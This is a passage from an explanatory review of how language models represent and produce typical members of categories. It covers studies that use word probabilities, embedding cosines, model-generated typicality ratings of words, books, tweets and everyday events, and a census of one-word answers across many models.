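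The best of the 15 combinations, which used the average prototype and a network trained to classify images, predicted both of a person's choices correctly 15.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, because there are 20 ways to pick a most and a least typical picture from five. Predictions based on the other participants' choices were correct 32.75% of the time, so the best combination closed a little over a third of the gap between guessing and that ceiling. Its lead over some of the other combinations was not statistically significant.

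The 15 models tied even though their predictions differed. When Inbar and Golan generated artificial choices from one model at a time, only that model reached the ceiling. The tie probably arose because no model is close enough to human judgment to stand out, or because a single set of five pictures per category contains too little information. The axis models were clearly the best at telling which category a picture belonged to, but they had no such advantage in predicting typicality. The same could be true of text, where researchers also compute prototypes by averaging embeddings. A model that reliably recognises an apology may still be poor at picking out the best example of one.

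## Typicality in a model's word probabilities and internal representations

People confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "a penguin is a bird". A language model takes about as long over either sentence, but it may give their words different probabilities, and Misra and colleagues used those probabilities in place of response times. Their score for a robin was

log p("bird" | "A robin is a"),

the logarithm of the probability that "bird" comes next after "A robin is a". Taking logarithms leaves the order of the items unchanged. If the model's typicality gradient resembles people's, robins should score higher than penguins.

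### The category's probability, given the item

The probability of a whole sentence depends on much besides typicality. Common words are more probable than rare ones. Fewer words can follow "an" than "a", which makes "ostrich" more probable after its article. Models also split rare words into pieces. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and the second piece gets a very high probability because hardly anything else can follow "ostr". Misra and colleagues avoided these problems by putting the item in the condition, the part after the vertical bar. The model is then given the robin or the ostrich, and the score depends only on the probability of "bird", which is the same word every time.

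This has a drawback for anyone interested in requests. A model that writes something on request is choosing an item given a category, not a category given an item. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(item | category) = p(category | item) × p(item) / p(category).

The score captures only the first factor on the right. Suppose a model gives the label "out-of-office reply" a probability of 0.9 after the standard reply and 0.6 after the haiku, and the standard wording is 1,000 times as common in text as the haiku. The ratio of the label probabilities is only 1.5 to 1, but the model would write the standard reply 1,500 times as often. Real models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly from one prompt to another, but a small difference in score could still accompany a very large difference in how often the model writes each reply.

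Misra and colleagues tested models such as GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, which are very small by today's standards. The rank correlations with Rosch's ratings ranged from .24 to .41, and larger models generally did better. For comparison, the researchers trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts of phrases in Wikipedia. After "A robin is a", its prediction depends almost entirely on how often "bird" follows those four words. Its correlation was the lowest, but several of the smaller neural models did little better, so some of the agreement with people may come from memorized phrases.

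The models' gradients were also flatter than people's, but this result depends on using log-probabilities. For example, three items with log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 score 1, 0.5 and 0 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their probabilities are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, which rescale to 1, 0.27 and 0. The order is the same, but the middle item is much closer to the bottom. Nothing in Rosch's seven-point scale determines which version to compare with it.

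A second test used the finding that people generalize new facts more readily from typical items. The researchers made up properties with nonsense words and measured the probability of "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax", across 12,180 such pairs. A model might score well just by repeating "can dax". To correct for this, they measured the probability of the same property for the wrong category (all fruits, for example), and of the original conclusion after a scrambled first sentence. These two controls accounted for 43% of the variation in the scores. After the researchers subtracted their effects, the correlations with typicality still ranged from .27 to .45. They could not test the 5-gram model this way because the item was too far back to fall within its context. Model size made almost no difference.

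Misra and colleagues tested only small models and measured typicality in only one way, so their results are too narrow to support their conclusion that exposure to text alone is not enough to learn human-like typicality. When other researchers asked ChatGPT to rate typicality, its ratings correlated with human ratings at .60 to .64.

### Varied copies and narrower categories

A result from one model may be a quirk of that model. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the first test with 50 variants of each model, each made by switching off a different random selection of about 10% of the model's neurons. Averaged over all categories, the variants agreed with people less than the original models did, and the researchers concluded that single models overstate typicality effects. The variants may also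 have agreed less because losing a tenth of its neurons makes a model worse. When more than 50% of the neurons were switched off, the correlations disappeared.

Roberts and colleagues also looked at each category separately, which is the better comparison. The probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" can be compared with its probability after "A penguin is a", but it is harder to compare with the probability of "furniture" after "A chair is a". Suppose people rate an apple at 95, a chair at 90, an olive at 50 and a lamp at 45, and a model scores them at 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The model ranks the fruit and the furniture correctly, so ρ = 1 within each category. When all four items are ranked together, ρ falls to 0.8 because the model gives fruit higher scores. With other numbers, pooling could raise the correlation instead.

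Nearly all the separate correlations were statistically significant, but they varied a great deal. In the BERT variants, the typicality effect was stronger for categories whose items appeared more often in the training text. Across the ten categories, its strength had a correlation of .70 with the average frequency of the items. The correlation rose to .98 without tools and toys, but removing the two worst-fitting points out of ten will improve almost any trend. Within categories, the researchers found no link between how typical an item was and how often it appeared, so this result concerns which categories a model learns well and doesn't explain why robins rank as more typical birds than penguins.

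Typicality can also affect how a model uses a list. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave models half the items in a category and asked whether some other item was on the list. Two of the six models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave "absent" a lower probability for typical items than for atypical ones, but only after the researchers excluded low-probability answers. People would probably behave similarly, since someone who scans a long list of birds is surer that "ostrich" wasn't on it than that "robin" wasn't. If the effect holds for packing lists, a model checking one would be more likely to overlook a missing toothbrush than a missing snorkel.

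Most of this work uses broad categories such as "bird" and "furniture". In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) studied 187 narrower categories in Italian, such as "dog" and "drinking glass". They asked 365 people to list types of each and scored every answer by how readily people came up with it. For each category, they then compared a sentence containing the highest-scoring answer with one containing the lowest, such as "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" and "a shot glass is a type of glass". A model was correct if its word probabilities made the first sentence less surprising.

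Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy depended on how far apart the two items were for people:

| | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 57 | 55 | 75 |
| Best model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 59% | 61% | 70% |
| Average of eight models | 47% | 52% | 61% |

The rise suggests that the models' probabilities follow human judgments where the differences in typicality are large. With only 55 to 75 categories in each group, 59% is within the range expected by chance, but 70% is not. The human scores are a form of production norm. Pedrotti and colleagues used the surprisal of the whole sentence, so part of a model's success or failure may have nothing to do with typicality. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to the sentence with the tumbler simply because the tumbler's name is a more common phrase.

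### Similarity to a category's average or name

The other way to look for typicality without asking a question is to use a model's embeddings. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = Σ_k u_k v_k / (√(Σ_k u_k²) √(Σ_k v_k²)).

The cosine between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. An item's typicality is then the cosine between its embedding and one that represents the category. That can be the average embedding of the category's members, as in the average-prototype model, or the embedding of the category's name, so that a robin's score is the cosine between "robin" and "bird". Using the name doesn't quite follow prototype theory, because the embedding of "bird" reflects how people use the word, including when they talk about bird feeders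 and bird flu.

Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, used category averages for 27 categories and found that category names gave comparable results. They compared the models with the American production norms of Castro, Curley and Hertzog rather than typicality ratings, so even a perfect model of typicality would not correlate perfectly with the human data.

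MiniLM, a small model that produces sentence embeddings, had the highest average rank correlation of the language models, at .43. GloVe, a set of fixed word embeddings from 2014, scored .42, and the lowest-scoring language model scored .09. The best of the models trained to classify images scored only .15. To test the image models, Vemuri and colleagues collected pictures of each item, removed most of the backgrounds and averaged the embeddings. Averaging mattered a lot, because with one randomly chosen picture per bird, the correlation for one vision model ranged from −.25 to .47 over 100 attempts.

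The researchers then combined a language model with a vision model and reached a correlation of .50 with the best pair, MiniLM and AlexNet. They took this as evidence that vision adds something that language lacks. But they fitted the combination separately in each category, to the same human data they used to score it. With this method, even adding random numbers as a second predictor would raise a correlation of .43, on average to about .48 in a category of 20 items and about .45 in a category of 50. The researchers also picked the best of all the possible pairs. This leaves little improvement for vision to explain. Results from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text together, support this conclusion, because its text embeddings alone reached .41 and adding its picture embeddings did not improve on that.

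### Category boundaries without typicality

Shani and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the largest study of this kind. They examined more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They combined Rosch's ratings from 1973 and 1975 with McCloskey and Glucksberg's, giving 1,049 items in 34 categories.

The study compares two types of model. Encoders, such as BERT, read a whole text at once and usually learn by filling in missing words. Decoders, such as Llama and the models behind chatbots, read from left to right and learn to predict the next word.

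Shani and colleagues first tested whether the embeddings contain human categories. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the items into as many groups as there were human categories, based only on the distances between embeddings. The groups' agreement with the human categories was well above chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it averaged about .45 for static embeddings and .55 for each model's best layer (one of the successive stages in which a model processes text). BERT-large reached .60 with only 340 million parameters. The exact scores are uncertain, because a table in the paper's appendix lists no static score above .29 for any of the three datasets. That table also contains negative values for a measure that can't be negative, so the table itself may contain errors.

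The results for typicality were different. The researchers correlated each item's cosine with its human rating, first using the static embeddings and then the layer that best separated the categories. The table shows some of the results. Word2vec, like GloVe, is a set of fixed word embeddings, so it has no layers to choose from. T5 combines an encoder with a decoder.

| Model | Rosch 1975, static | Rosch 1975, best layer for categories | McCloskey and Glucksberg, static | McCloskey and Glucksberg, best layer for categories |
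|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | .35 | – | .44 | – |
| GloVe | .33 | – | .35 | – |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | .32 | .06 | .29 | .15 |
| BERT-large | .28 | .15 | .25 | .03 |
| T5-large | .26 | .23 | .18 | .28 |
| RoBERTa-large | .04 | .04 | −.03 | −.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B (decoder) | .14 | .11 | .20 | .10 |
| Llama 3 70B (decoder) | .16 | .02 | .16 | .05 |

On these two datasets, no decoder had a correlation above .20. A few correlations were higher on the 1973 data, but they are unreliable because that dataset has only 48 items.

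Shani and colleagues concluded that encoders match people better than much larger decoders do, and suggested that understanding and generating language may need different mechanisms. The evidence is weak for typicality. The encoders' lead comes from BERT-large and CLIP's text encoders. Among other encoders, RoBERTa's correlations are close to zero, and DeBERTa did no better than a typical decoder. Most of the lead also disappears in the layer that best separates the categories. Encoders still came out ahead in a fairer comparison with matched training data, but the researchers reported that result for category boundaries and compression, not for typicality.

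Their explanation for the low correlations is that language models compress concepts more than people do and lose the finer distinctions. They measured this with a cost,

L = I(X; C) + β (1/|X|) Σ_c Σ_(i in c) ‖e_i − ē_c‖².

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. The second is the average squared distance between an item's embedding e_i and the average embedding ē_c of its category, weighted by β (the researchers used 1). The sum of the two terms was always lower for groups found by k-means than for human categories. K-means works by making the second term small, while human categories developed for other reasons, so human categories would probably have the higher sum in any set of embeddings. The sum also showed no significant correlation with how well 13 models did on a general knowledge test.

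### Reasons to doubt the measure

The best reason to doubt that decoders lack typicality is that word2vec, a 2013 model that can't write a sentence, has a higher correlation than any decoder in both datasets in the table. Decoders can explain how robins and penguins differ when asked, so they are unlikely to have lost a distinction that word2vec captures. More likely, the measure suits word2vec and does not suit decoders.

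One difference is that word2vec represents each word only by a single embedding, while a decoder's static embeddings are just the input, before any processing. The decoder's embeddings also stand for pieces of words, and Llama splits the items in this study into 2.2 pieces on average. Shani and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the pieces, but an average of "ostr" and "ich" may contain little about ostriches. They found no relation between their results and the way models split words, so splitting is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

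The contextual embeddings come from later layers, but the only context was the sentence "This is a robin." Processing that sentence doesn't require a decoder to compare robins with other birds or compute how typical they are, and a person reading it would not necessarily think about typicality either. The researchers also chose the layer that best separated categories. Inbar and Golan found that, for images, separating categories and predicting typicality are different tasks, so the chosen layer may predict typicality poorly.

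Pooling the categories may also have lowered the correlations. In the paper's tables, a correlation of .084 for Rosch's 1975 items is statistically significant but one of .082 is not. That threshold fits a sample of about 550 items, so Shani and colleagues apparently calculated a single correlation across all ten categories. If fruits tend to have higher cosines with "fruit" than furniture has with "furniture", even a model that ordered the items in every category correctly would score below 1. It is also unclear whether the cosines were measured against the category's name, as the paper's text says, or the category's average, as its table captions say.

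Cosine can be misleading because a few large numbers can dominate it. For example, the embeddings (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have nothing in common in the first two positions, but their cosine is 0.99 because of the third. If every embedding in a model has the same large number in the same position, all the cosines will be high, and differences between robins and penguins will barely affect them.

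This seems to affect large language models more than older word embeddings. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared cosine with a measure that ranks the numbers within each embedding and correlates the ranks, so that a huge value counts as no more than the highest rank. For Llama 3 70B, switching to ranks raised the correlation with human judgments of similarity from .71 to .77, and with judgments of how related two things are from .67 to .76. It made almost no difference for the older embeddings. A study that uses only cosine therefore puts decoders such as Llama at a disadvantage. In these tests the disadvantage was less than .10, so the choice of cosine can explain only part of the gap between Llama and word2vec.

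### Representations formed in context

Xu and colleagues also obtained the embeddings from descriptions instead of isolated words. They gave a model several examples of descriptions paired with the right words, followed by a description alone, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the embedding from the next-to-last layer when the model was about to produce the word. By then the model has to have identified what the description refers to, so the embedding should represent the concept and not just the spelling of a word.

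With these embeddings, Llama 3 70B did much better than older, fixed word embeddings. Its similarity scores had a correlation of .78 with people's, compared with .46 for FastText. When Xu and colleagues assigned 962 objects to 23 categories by finding the nearest category average, they were right 91% of the time with Llama's embeddings and 78% with FastText's. Word2vec and GloVe also did worse than Llama on both tasks. In the study by Shani and colleagues, however, word2vec beat Llama 3 70B and other decoders. The tasks and the human data were different, but the reversal suggests that how the embeddings are obtained matters a great deal.

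The most relevant test used human ratings of features within a category, such as how large or how dangerous different animals are, for 52 combinations of category and feature. For each combination, the researchers gave the model two extreme examples, such as an ant and a whale for size, and asked it to rate every other animal. They took the embedding at the moment the model was asked for each rating and measured how far it lay along the line from the ant's embedding to the whale's, without using the model's answer.

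The median rank correlation with people's ratings was .82, and 48 of the 52 combinations had a correlation above .5. Because the model had been given the two extremes, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis without them, and the median fell only to .80. The weakest result was for the age of clothing. GloVe, the best of the older embeddings at this task, did worse on most combinations, but it was given only a line from "small" to "big", while the model was given two examples from the category.

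These results show that a decoder's embeddings can contain finely graded information about features such as size and danger, and that this information orders the members of a category much as people do. Low cosines between isolated words are therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. But a model could order every bird correctly by size, speed and danger and still weight these features wrongly when judging which bird is most typical. Family resemblance depends on how features combine across a whole category, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

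Their method would be easy to adapt to typicality. The line from ant to whale works much like the ideal direction in the formula of Voorspoels and colleagues. A researcher could use a robin and a penguin as the two extremes and check whether other birds fall between them in order of typicality. For out-of-office replies, the extremes could be the standard reply and the haiku. But the haiku also differs from the standard reply in length and humour, and the line might measure either of those instead, so the test would need several different pairs of extremes.

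Even a good result would not show that a model uses the typicality gradient when it writes. Xu and colleagues caution that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text. In the feature test, the embeddings came from a model that was about to give a rating, so reading them is close to reading the rating itself.

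## Typicality when a model is asked to rate

Researchers can also ask a model directly how typical an item is, as Rosch asked her students. This method works for anything that fits into a prompt, including a whole email, and it has produced some of the closest agreement with people so far. But nearly all the evidence comes from single words, books, tweets and everyday events.

### Words in five languages

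Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o-mini rate the typicality of items from eight categories (animals, clothes, fruits, musical instruments, professions, sports, vegetables and vehicles) in five languages. In each prompt, they told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country, explained typicality using a robin and a penguin as examples, and asked for a rating from 1 to 10, with decimals allowed. They asked about each item ten times and ranked the items by average rating.

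They compared these rankings with production norms, not with typicality ratings. The table shows the average rank correlation over the eight categories.

| Language | People who produced the norms | Correlation with the model | Estimated share of GPT-4o's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 200 university students | .74 | 2.9% |
| English (US) | 246 adults of all ages | .69 | 28% |
| German | 20 people, with no time limit | .46 | 1.8% |
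| Spanish | 284 psychology students | .44 | 2.8% |
| Portuguese | more than 300 children aged 3 to 12 | .17 | 2.3% |

Gupta and colleagues expected more training data in a language to bring closer agreement, but French and Spanish have almost the same share and very different correlations. The norms differ at least as much as the languages do. In the German set, an item that two people named ranks above an item that one person named, so much of the ranking is due to chance. The Portuguese set has a worse flaw, because the model answered as a 35-year-old while the norms came from children, some aged three, so a real Portuguese adult might not have matched them well either.

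The children can't fully explain this, though. When the researchers prompted the model in Portuguese and compared its ratings with the norms for the other four languages, none of which came from children, every correlation was below .39. So the model's Portuguese ratings or the translated prompt was probably worse too.

Human typicality norms differ between languages. The average correlation between two languages ranged from .25 to .71, with English and French the closest pair. The model's ratings in different languages correlated at .33 to .78, and for most pairs without Portuguese, they agreed more than the human norms did. This could mean that the model partly uses the same typicality gradient in every language. It could also mean only that one model answering one question gives more uniform ratings than studies by five research teams with different time limits and age groups.

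When prompted in German or Spanish, the model gave ratings that correlated above .58 with the American norms, higher than with the norms from Germany or Spain. This may reflect an American gradient, but it may also reflect which items were compared. Comparisons across languages used only the 6 to 15 items per category found in all five sets, while comparisons within a language used all the items, typically about 49. Items that people in five countries named are likely to be familiar and to have well-measured positions, which could raise the correlations. The shared sets are also so small that chance matters a lot. If two orderings of six items are unrelated, ρ still has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a single category with six shared items is very weak evidence.

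The model did best on animals, and well on musical instruments and most of the sports lists. It did poorly on professions, vegetables and vehicles, where some correlations were negative. The likely reason for professions is that the lists are long, with a median of 193 entries, most of which hardly anyone named. Vegetables differ between countries, and so do the norms for them. Neither reason explains the result for vehicles, because the five countries agreed about vehicles more than about almost anything else.

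### Books and tweets

The closest evidence on requested texts comes from ratings of documents. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, a model now several generations old, 1,000 short descriptions of books and asked it to rate how typical each book was of the mystery genre, from 0 to 100. Half the descriptions were of books that Goodreads users had labelled most often as mysteries. About ten people had rated each book from the same description. The researchers tested the romance genre in the same way with a second set of books.

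The researchers also took 900 tweets by members of the US Congress, half by Democrats and half by Republicans, and asked how typical each was of each party. About 15 people per party rated each tweet without knowing who wrote it.

GPT-4's scores had a Pearson correlation of .91 with the average human rating for mystery and .92 for romance. For the tweets, the correlations were .88 for the Democratic Party and .82 for the Republican Party. In every case, GPT-4's scores predicted one person's ratings better than another person's ratings did, which is usually true of a good model of the group.

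### Agreement within one category

These correlations pool members of a category with non-members, which makes agreement look closer than it is where it matters. Suppose people give mysteries an average of 80 and other books an average of 20, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. A program that gives every mystery 100 and every other book 0 has no information about which mysteries are typical. Its correlation with people's ratings is half the distance between the two averages divided by the overall standard deviation:

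r = 30 / √(30² + 15²) = 0.89.

On the real data, such a program would have reached roughly .80, assuming that GPT-4 separated mysteries from other books about as sharply as people did. Much of the .91 therefore reflects the ability to recognise a mystery. To remove this advantage, Le Mens and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for members and non-members:

| Concept | All documents | Members only | Non-members only |
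|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery | .91 | .74 | .75 |
| Romance | .92 | .70 | .82 |
| Democratic Party | .88 | .52 | .83 |
| Republican Party | .82 | .65 | .72 |

In an earlier version of the study, a working paper from June 2023, Le Mens and colleagues had reported lower figures, including .69 for mysteries and .42 for Democrats' own tweets. (A chart in the working paper attaches the .42 to Republicans' tweets, but its table and the published version agree that it belongs to the Democrats.)

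The column for members is the one that matters for requests, because any competent model asked for an out-of-office reply will write one, and the open question is which kind. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .74 means that GPT-4 and the average rater order about three quarters of pairs of mysteries the same way, and a correlation of .52 means that they agree on about two thirds of pairs of Democrats' tweets, where guessing would give half. The replies a model might plausibly write are probably more alike than 500 assorted mysteries, which would make them harder to rank.

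Part of the drop is unavoidable, because people's averages are less reliable within a category, where the items differ less but the raters' personal remainders are no smaller. This unreliability probably doesn't explain all of it, though. Averaging 20 of GPT-4's scores raised the correlation for Democrats' own tweets from .52 to .58. By the formulas for the ceiling on a model's agreement with people, .58 would be the best possible result only if two raters' scores for these tweets correlated at about .03, which would mean people had almost no shared idea of a typical Democratic tweet.

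Le Mens and colleagues suggest that tweets contain less information than book descriptions. When they treated any score above 50 as a guess that the document belonged to the category, GPT-4 was correct for about 90% of book descriptions and 80% of tweets. A tweet that congratulates a school team could come from either party, so it isn't obvious how typical of Democrats it is.

### The same documents, other methods

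The book descriptions and tweets also allow a direct comparison with the methods based on probabilities and embeddings. Before GPT-4, the best method of Le Mens and colleagues was to train BERT on 680,000 book descriptions with genre labels. They then scored each description by the log probability BERT gave to the label "mystery". Misra and colleagues used a similar score, but Le Mens and colleagues trained their model for the purpose. The method reached .87 over all books and .67 within mysteries, although the labels showed only whether a book was a mystery, not how typical it was. For Democrats' own tweets it reached .30.

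Without training, cosines between BERT's embeddings and the average mystery gave only .07. Newer embeddings from OpenAI reached .76 for mysteries but only .11 for tweets and the Democratic Party. After the researchers trained a classifier on a million tweets represented by the same embeddings, the figure for the Democratic Party rose to .66. The embeddings evidently contained relevant information that cosine did not capture. This is good evidence that low cosines reflect the measure more than the model.

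Asking a model for typicality ratings can also fail. A small GPT-3 model gave more than 90% of the tweets a score of 50, and its scores for books were slightly negatively correlated with people's. Yet Le Mens and colleagues report excellent results from the same family of models after fine-tuning. Ratings are informative only if the model can use the rating scale correctly, so a poor result from an old or small model is weak evidence that it lacks a typicality gradient.

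### Traits and other ratings

Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, applied the method to stereotypes, asking, for example, how well "nerdy" fits the typical computer programmer. Fifty people in the United States and Canada rated 100 pairs of a trait and a profession. Their average ratings correlated at .88 with GPT-4's and at .82 with those of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose the pairs to cover the whole range of scores evenly, which gave them more clear-cut pairs than a random sample would have. The correlations are therefore probably somewhat inflated, much like the pooled figures for books.

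GPT-4's ratings correlated at .63 with a single person's ratings. The average of many other people's ratings correlated at only about .70 with that person's, so GPT-4 was not far below the ceiling.

Beucler and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's ratings predict people's choices. In one problem, they told 151 people how many nurses and politicians were in a group and that "Person L" was kind, then asked whether L was more likely to be a nurse or a politician. The predictor was the logarithm of the ratio of GPT-4's two ratings. If "nerdy" scored 80 for programmers and 10 for construction workers, the predictor would be ln(80/10) = 2.08. In a model fitted to these choices, a log ratio near zero ("helpful" for a consultant or an aerobics instructor) predicted a 51% chance of choosing the consultant. For "loud" and a high school coach or a librarian, the predicted chance of choosing the coach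 was 94%. Agreement with people's ratings could in principle come from a shared habit of using scales in a certain way, but that is a less plausible explanation for agreement with their choices.

Good results for genres and professions don't carry over to every kind of rating. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared models' and people's judgments of how common a feature is in a category, which is close to the quantity that family resemblance scores add up. Correlations ranged from .38 to .85 across models. Averaging several models' ratings gave correlations of .79 to .87, which usually matched or beat the best single model in the group. According to the University of Osaka's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026), models' ratings of 695 early-learned words matched people's well for concreteness but diverged for iconicity, how much a word resembles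 its meaning.

Newer models can also match people less well than older ones. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) simulated groups of raters and compared which statements they and real people treated as common sense. The correlation was .33 for GPT-3.5 and .13 for the later GPT-4o, while two random halves of the human sample correlated at .60. Some of the simulated groups also put nearly every statement at one extreme or the other. People place some items in the middle of the scale, and a rank correlation alone would not show that a model fails to do so.

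### Everyday events

Answering a request well often depends on knowing what usually happens. To write a good packing list for a wedding, for example, you need to know what people do at weddings. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, collected 2,354 everyday events, each with a typical and a less typical detail to follow it. In one example, Anahita thanks her boss, and the typical detail is that she means it, while the less typical one is that she is in tears. GPT-4o wrote most of the details, and the researchers filtered and corrected them.

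For each detail, three people in the United States rated how likely it was in general: very unlikely, unlikely, likely or very likely. This measures expected frequency, which can differ from typicality, although the two are probably close for events. The researchers reduced the ratings to "likely" or "unlikely" and compared the majority rating with results from 28 configurations of ten models. They asked all ten models the same question, both with and without written reasoning before the answer, and also used word probabilities from the eight open-weight models.

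Their measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the proportion of verdicts on which the model and the people agree, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each answers "likely". Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with written reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical details (0.43) and less typical ones (0.51). Chi and colleagues conclude that models and people mostly do not share commonsense knowledge about which events are typical.

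The measure doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Suppose people and a model each rate 90 of 100 details as likely, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is only 0.44. If each rated half the details as likely, agreement on 72 would give the same κ. The majority verdict of three people is also an unreliable standard. If each person gave the population's usual verdict 80% of the time, the majority would match it about 90% of the time. On evenly balanced questions, even a model that always gave the usual verdict would then reach a κ of only about 0.79.

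Unlike rank correlation, kappa ignores order and depends entirely on where people and the model each draw the line between "likely" and "unlikely". A model could rank every event as people do but have a lower κ because it calls something "likely" only above 70% instead of 50%. Many details in this study were near the line. People rated the typical detail above the less typical one in 80% of GPT-4o's pairs, but they called the first likely and the second unlikely in only 36%. The study therefore shows that models often give different verdicts from people, but not how differently they would order the events.

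A second experiment tested what people infer when a speaker mentions a detail of an event. If a friend says that Anahita thanked her boss "and hey, guess what, she meant it", most listeners infer that she usually doesn't mean it. Chi and colleagues put 450 of the events into short dialogues and asked 575 people, all of whom had passed a test of understanding implied meaning, how likely the detail was for the person in general. People lowered their estimates for typical details only when the speaker added "And hey, guess what", and raised them when the speaker mentioned the detail plainly. The inference that a detail was unusual for someone was stronger when it was unflattering to them.

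When people heard a less typical detail, they concluded that it was more usual for this person than they had thought. Only 6 of the 28 configurations showed both patterns, and four of the six were larger models that wrote out their reasoning. This matters for requests because people emphasize ordinary details for a reason. For example, someone who asks for an out-of-office reply that "actually gives the dates" has probably been given one without them.

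### No norms for requested texts

Nobody appears to have published typicality ratings for emails, recipes, packing lists, summaries or pieces of code, though several studies have collected related judgments. In Kvapil and Fajčík's *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (2025), people examined model-written recipes for memorised passages, creativity and nonsense, but not for typicality. In *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints* (2024), people rated the typicality of the situations described in sentences such as "The chef cooked the meal", not of the sentences as writing. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) draws on 1,346 people's judgments of whether a term covers particular items, which concern membership rather than typicality.

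The books and tweets remain the best substitute for everyday requests, though not a very close one. People rated the book, not the description, and publishers write descriptions partly to make the genre obvious. A thank-you note, unlike a political party, is a kind of text, and how typical it is depends on its length, order and tone as well as its subject. The correlations of .52 to .74 within categories are a reasonable first guess at how well a 2023 model would have rated emails. Current models may well do better, but there are no human ratings to check them against.

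Collecting enough human ratings of out-of-office replies would be affordable. Even if people agreed only at the low end of Barsalou's range, 21 raters per reply would give a reliable average. For 100 replies, that is 2,100 ratings, or 70 people rating 30 each. Le Mens and colleagues collected about 27,000 ratings from 903 people for the tweets in their study.

Choosing the replies would be harder. A sample written only by models might leave out kinds of reply that people send, and one written only by people might leave out kinds that users now receive from models. The raters would also need a separate question about quality. Otherwise they could rate a reply as less typical because it has a spelling mistake, although spelling mistakes are quite typical of real emails.

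### Leaked norms, wording and textbook knowledge

A model may have seen published norms in training, which is a problem for tests on words. Rosch's ratings have been in print since 1975. If a model has memorised that chair ranks first in the furniture list, its high rating for chairs reflects only recall. Gupta and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out for GPT-4o-mini. Their weak results for vehicles and professions suggest that it had not memorised whole tables, but it may still have memorised the best-known items.

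The more recent human ratings are less likely to have leaked into the model's training data. The tweets date from 2023, and GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Beucler and colleagues selected the pairs for their human raters from GPT-4's finished ratings, so the human ratings can't have influenced the model. Since agreement was high in both studies, leaked norms can't be the main reason that models' ratings resemble people's. New ratings for emails would also be safe from leakage until someone published them.

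Evidence is mixed on whether the wording of a prompt changes models' answers. When Beucler and colleagues tried other prompts and settings, GPT-4's correlation stayed between .85 and .89. Chi and colleagues asked about the same events with and without a few words of dialogue, and only GPT-5.4 with written reasoning gave the same verdict more than 80% of the time for both kinds of detail. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), which examines attempts to interpret legal language by asking models, calls the results brittle and frequently arbitrary.

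These findings are compatible. A correlation over 100 pairs, with 20 scores averaged for each, can stay the same while many single scores move a few points, but a small change can flip a yes-or-no verdict. Comparing two drafts of an apology is more like asking for a verdict, so someone doing that should probably ask the model more than once and in more than one way.

The last difficulty is that models have been trained on text about typicality. Gupta and colleagues explained the concept in their prompt with psychology's standard example. Beucler and colleagues told the model that it was an expert at reproducing the stereotypes people hold. Rosch also gave her raters instructions, including the remark about the Pekinese and the retriever, so explaining the task is fair. But her students rated the items using their own judgment, while a model given this kind of prompt predicts how other people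 would rate them.

The distinction hardly matters to a social scientist who wants cheap ratings, but it matters more to someone who asks a model to write an email, because the model won't necessarily follow its own prediction when it writes.

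## What a model produces when asked for one instance

Someone who asks a model for an out-of-office reply usually wants only one. The simplest way to study which one a model gives is to ask it for a member of a category many times, each time in a new conversation. Researchers can then identify the modal answer, which is the most frequent one, and measure the concentration of the answers, which is the share that goes to the most common ones.

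### One-word answers from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 prompts to 105 models from more than twenty labs. All but one of the prompts named a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh sent each prompt to nearly every model eight times, always in a new conversation, and collected about 78,000 usable answers.

When the models were asked for one instance of a category, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses in 28 of the 96 categories. These included the Sahara for deserts (99%), oak for trees (95%), hammer for tools (95%) and carrot for vegetables (92%). The most common answer made up 58% of responses in the median category and 23% in the least concentrated one, virtues, where it was "honesty". The only prompt without a category was "Pick a word", and 46% of the answers to it were "serendipity".

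Answers from the 87 models from major labs were slightly more concentrated than those from the whole panel, so small models do not explain these results. But the 105 models are not all independent. The panel includes 16 GPT models, for example, and models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than chance would predict.

To measure how far each model departs from the rest, Parikh scored every answer a by its surprisal,

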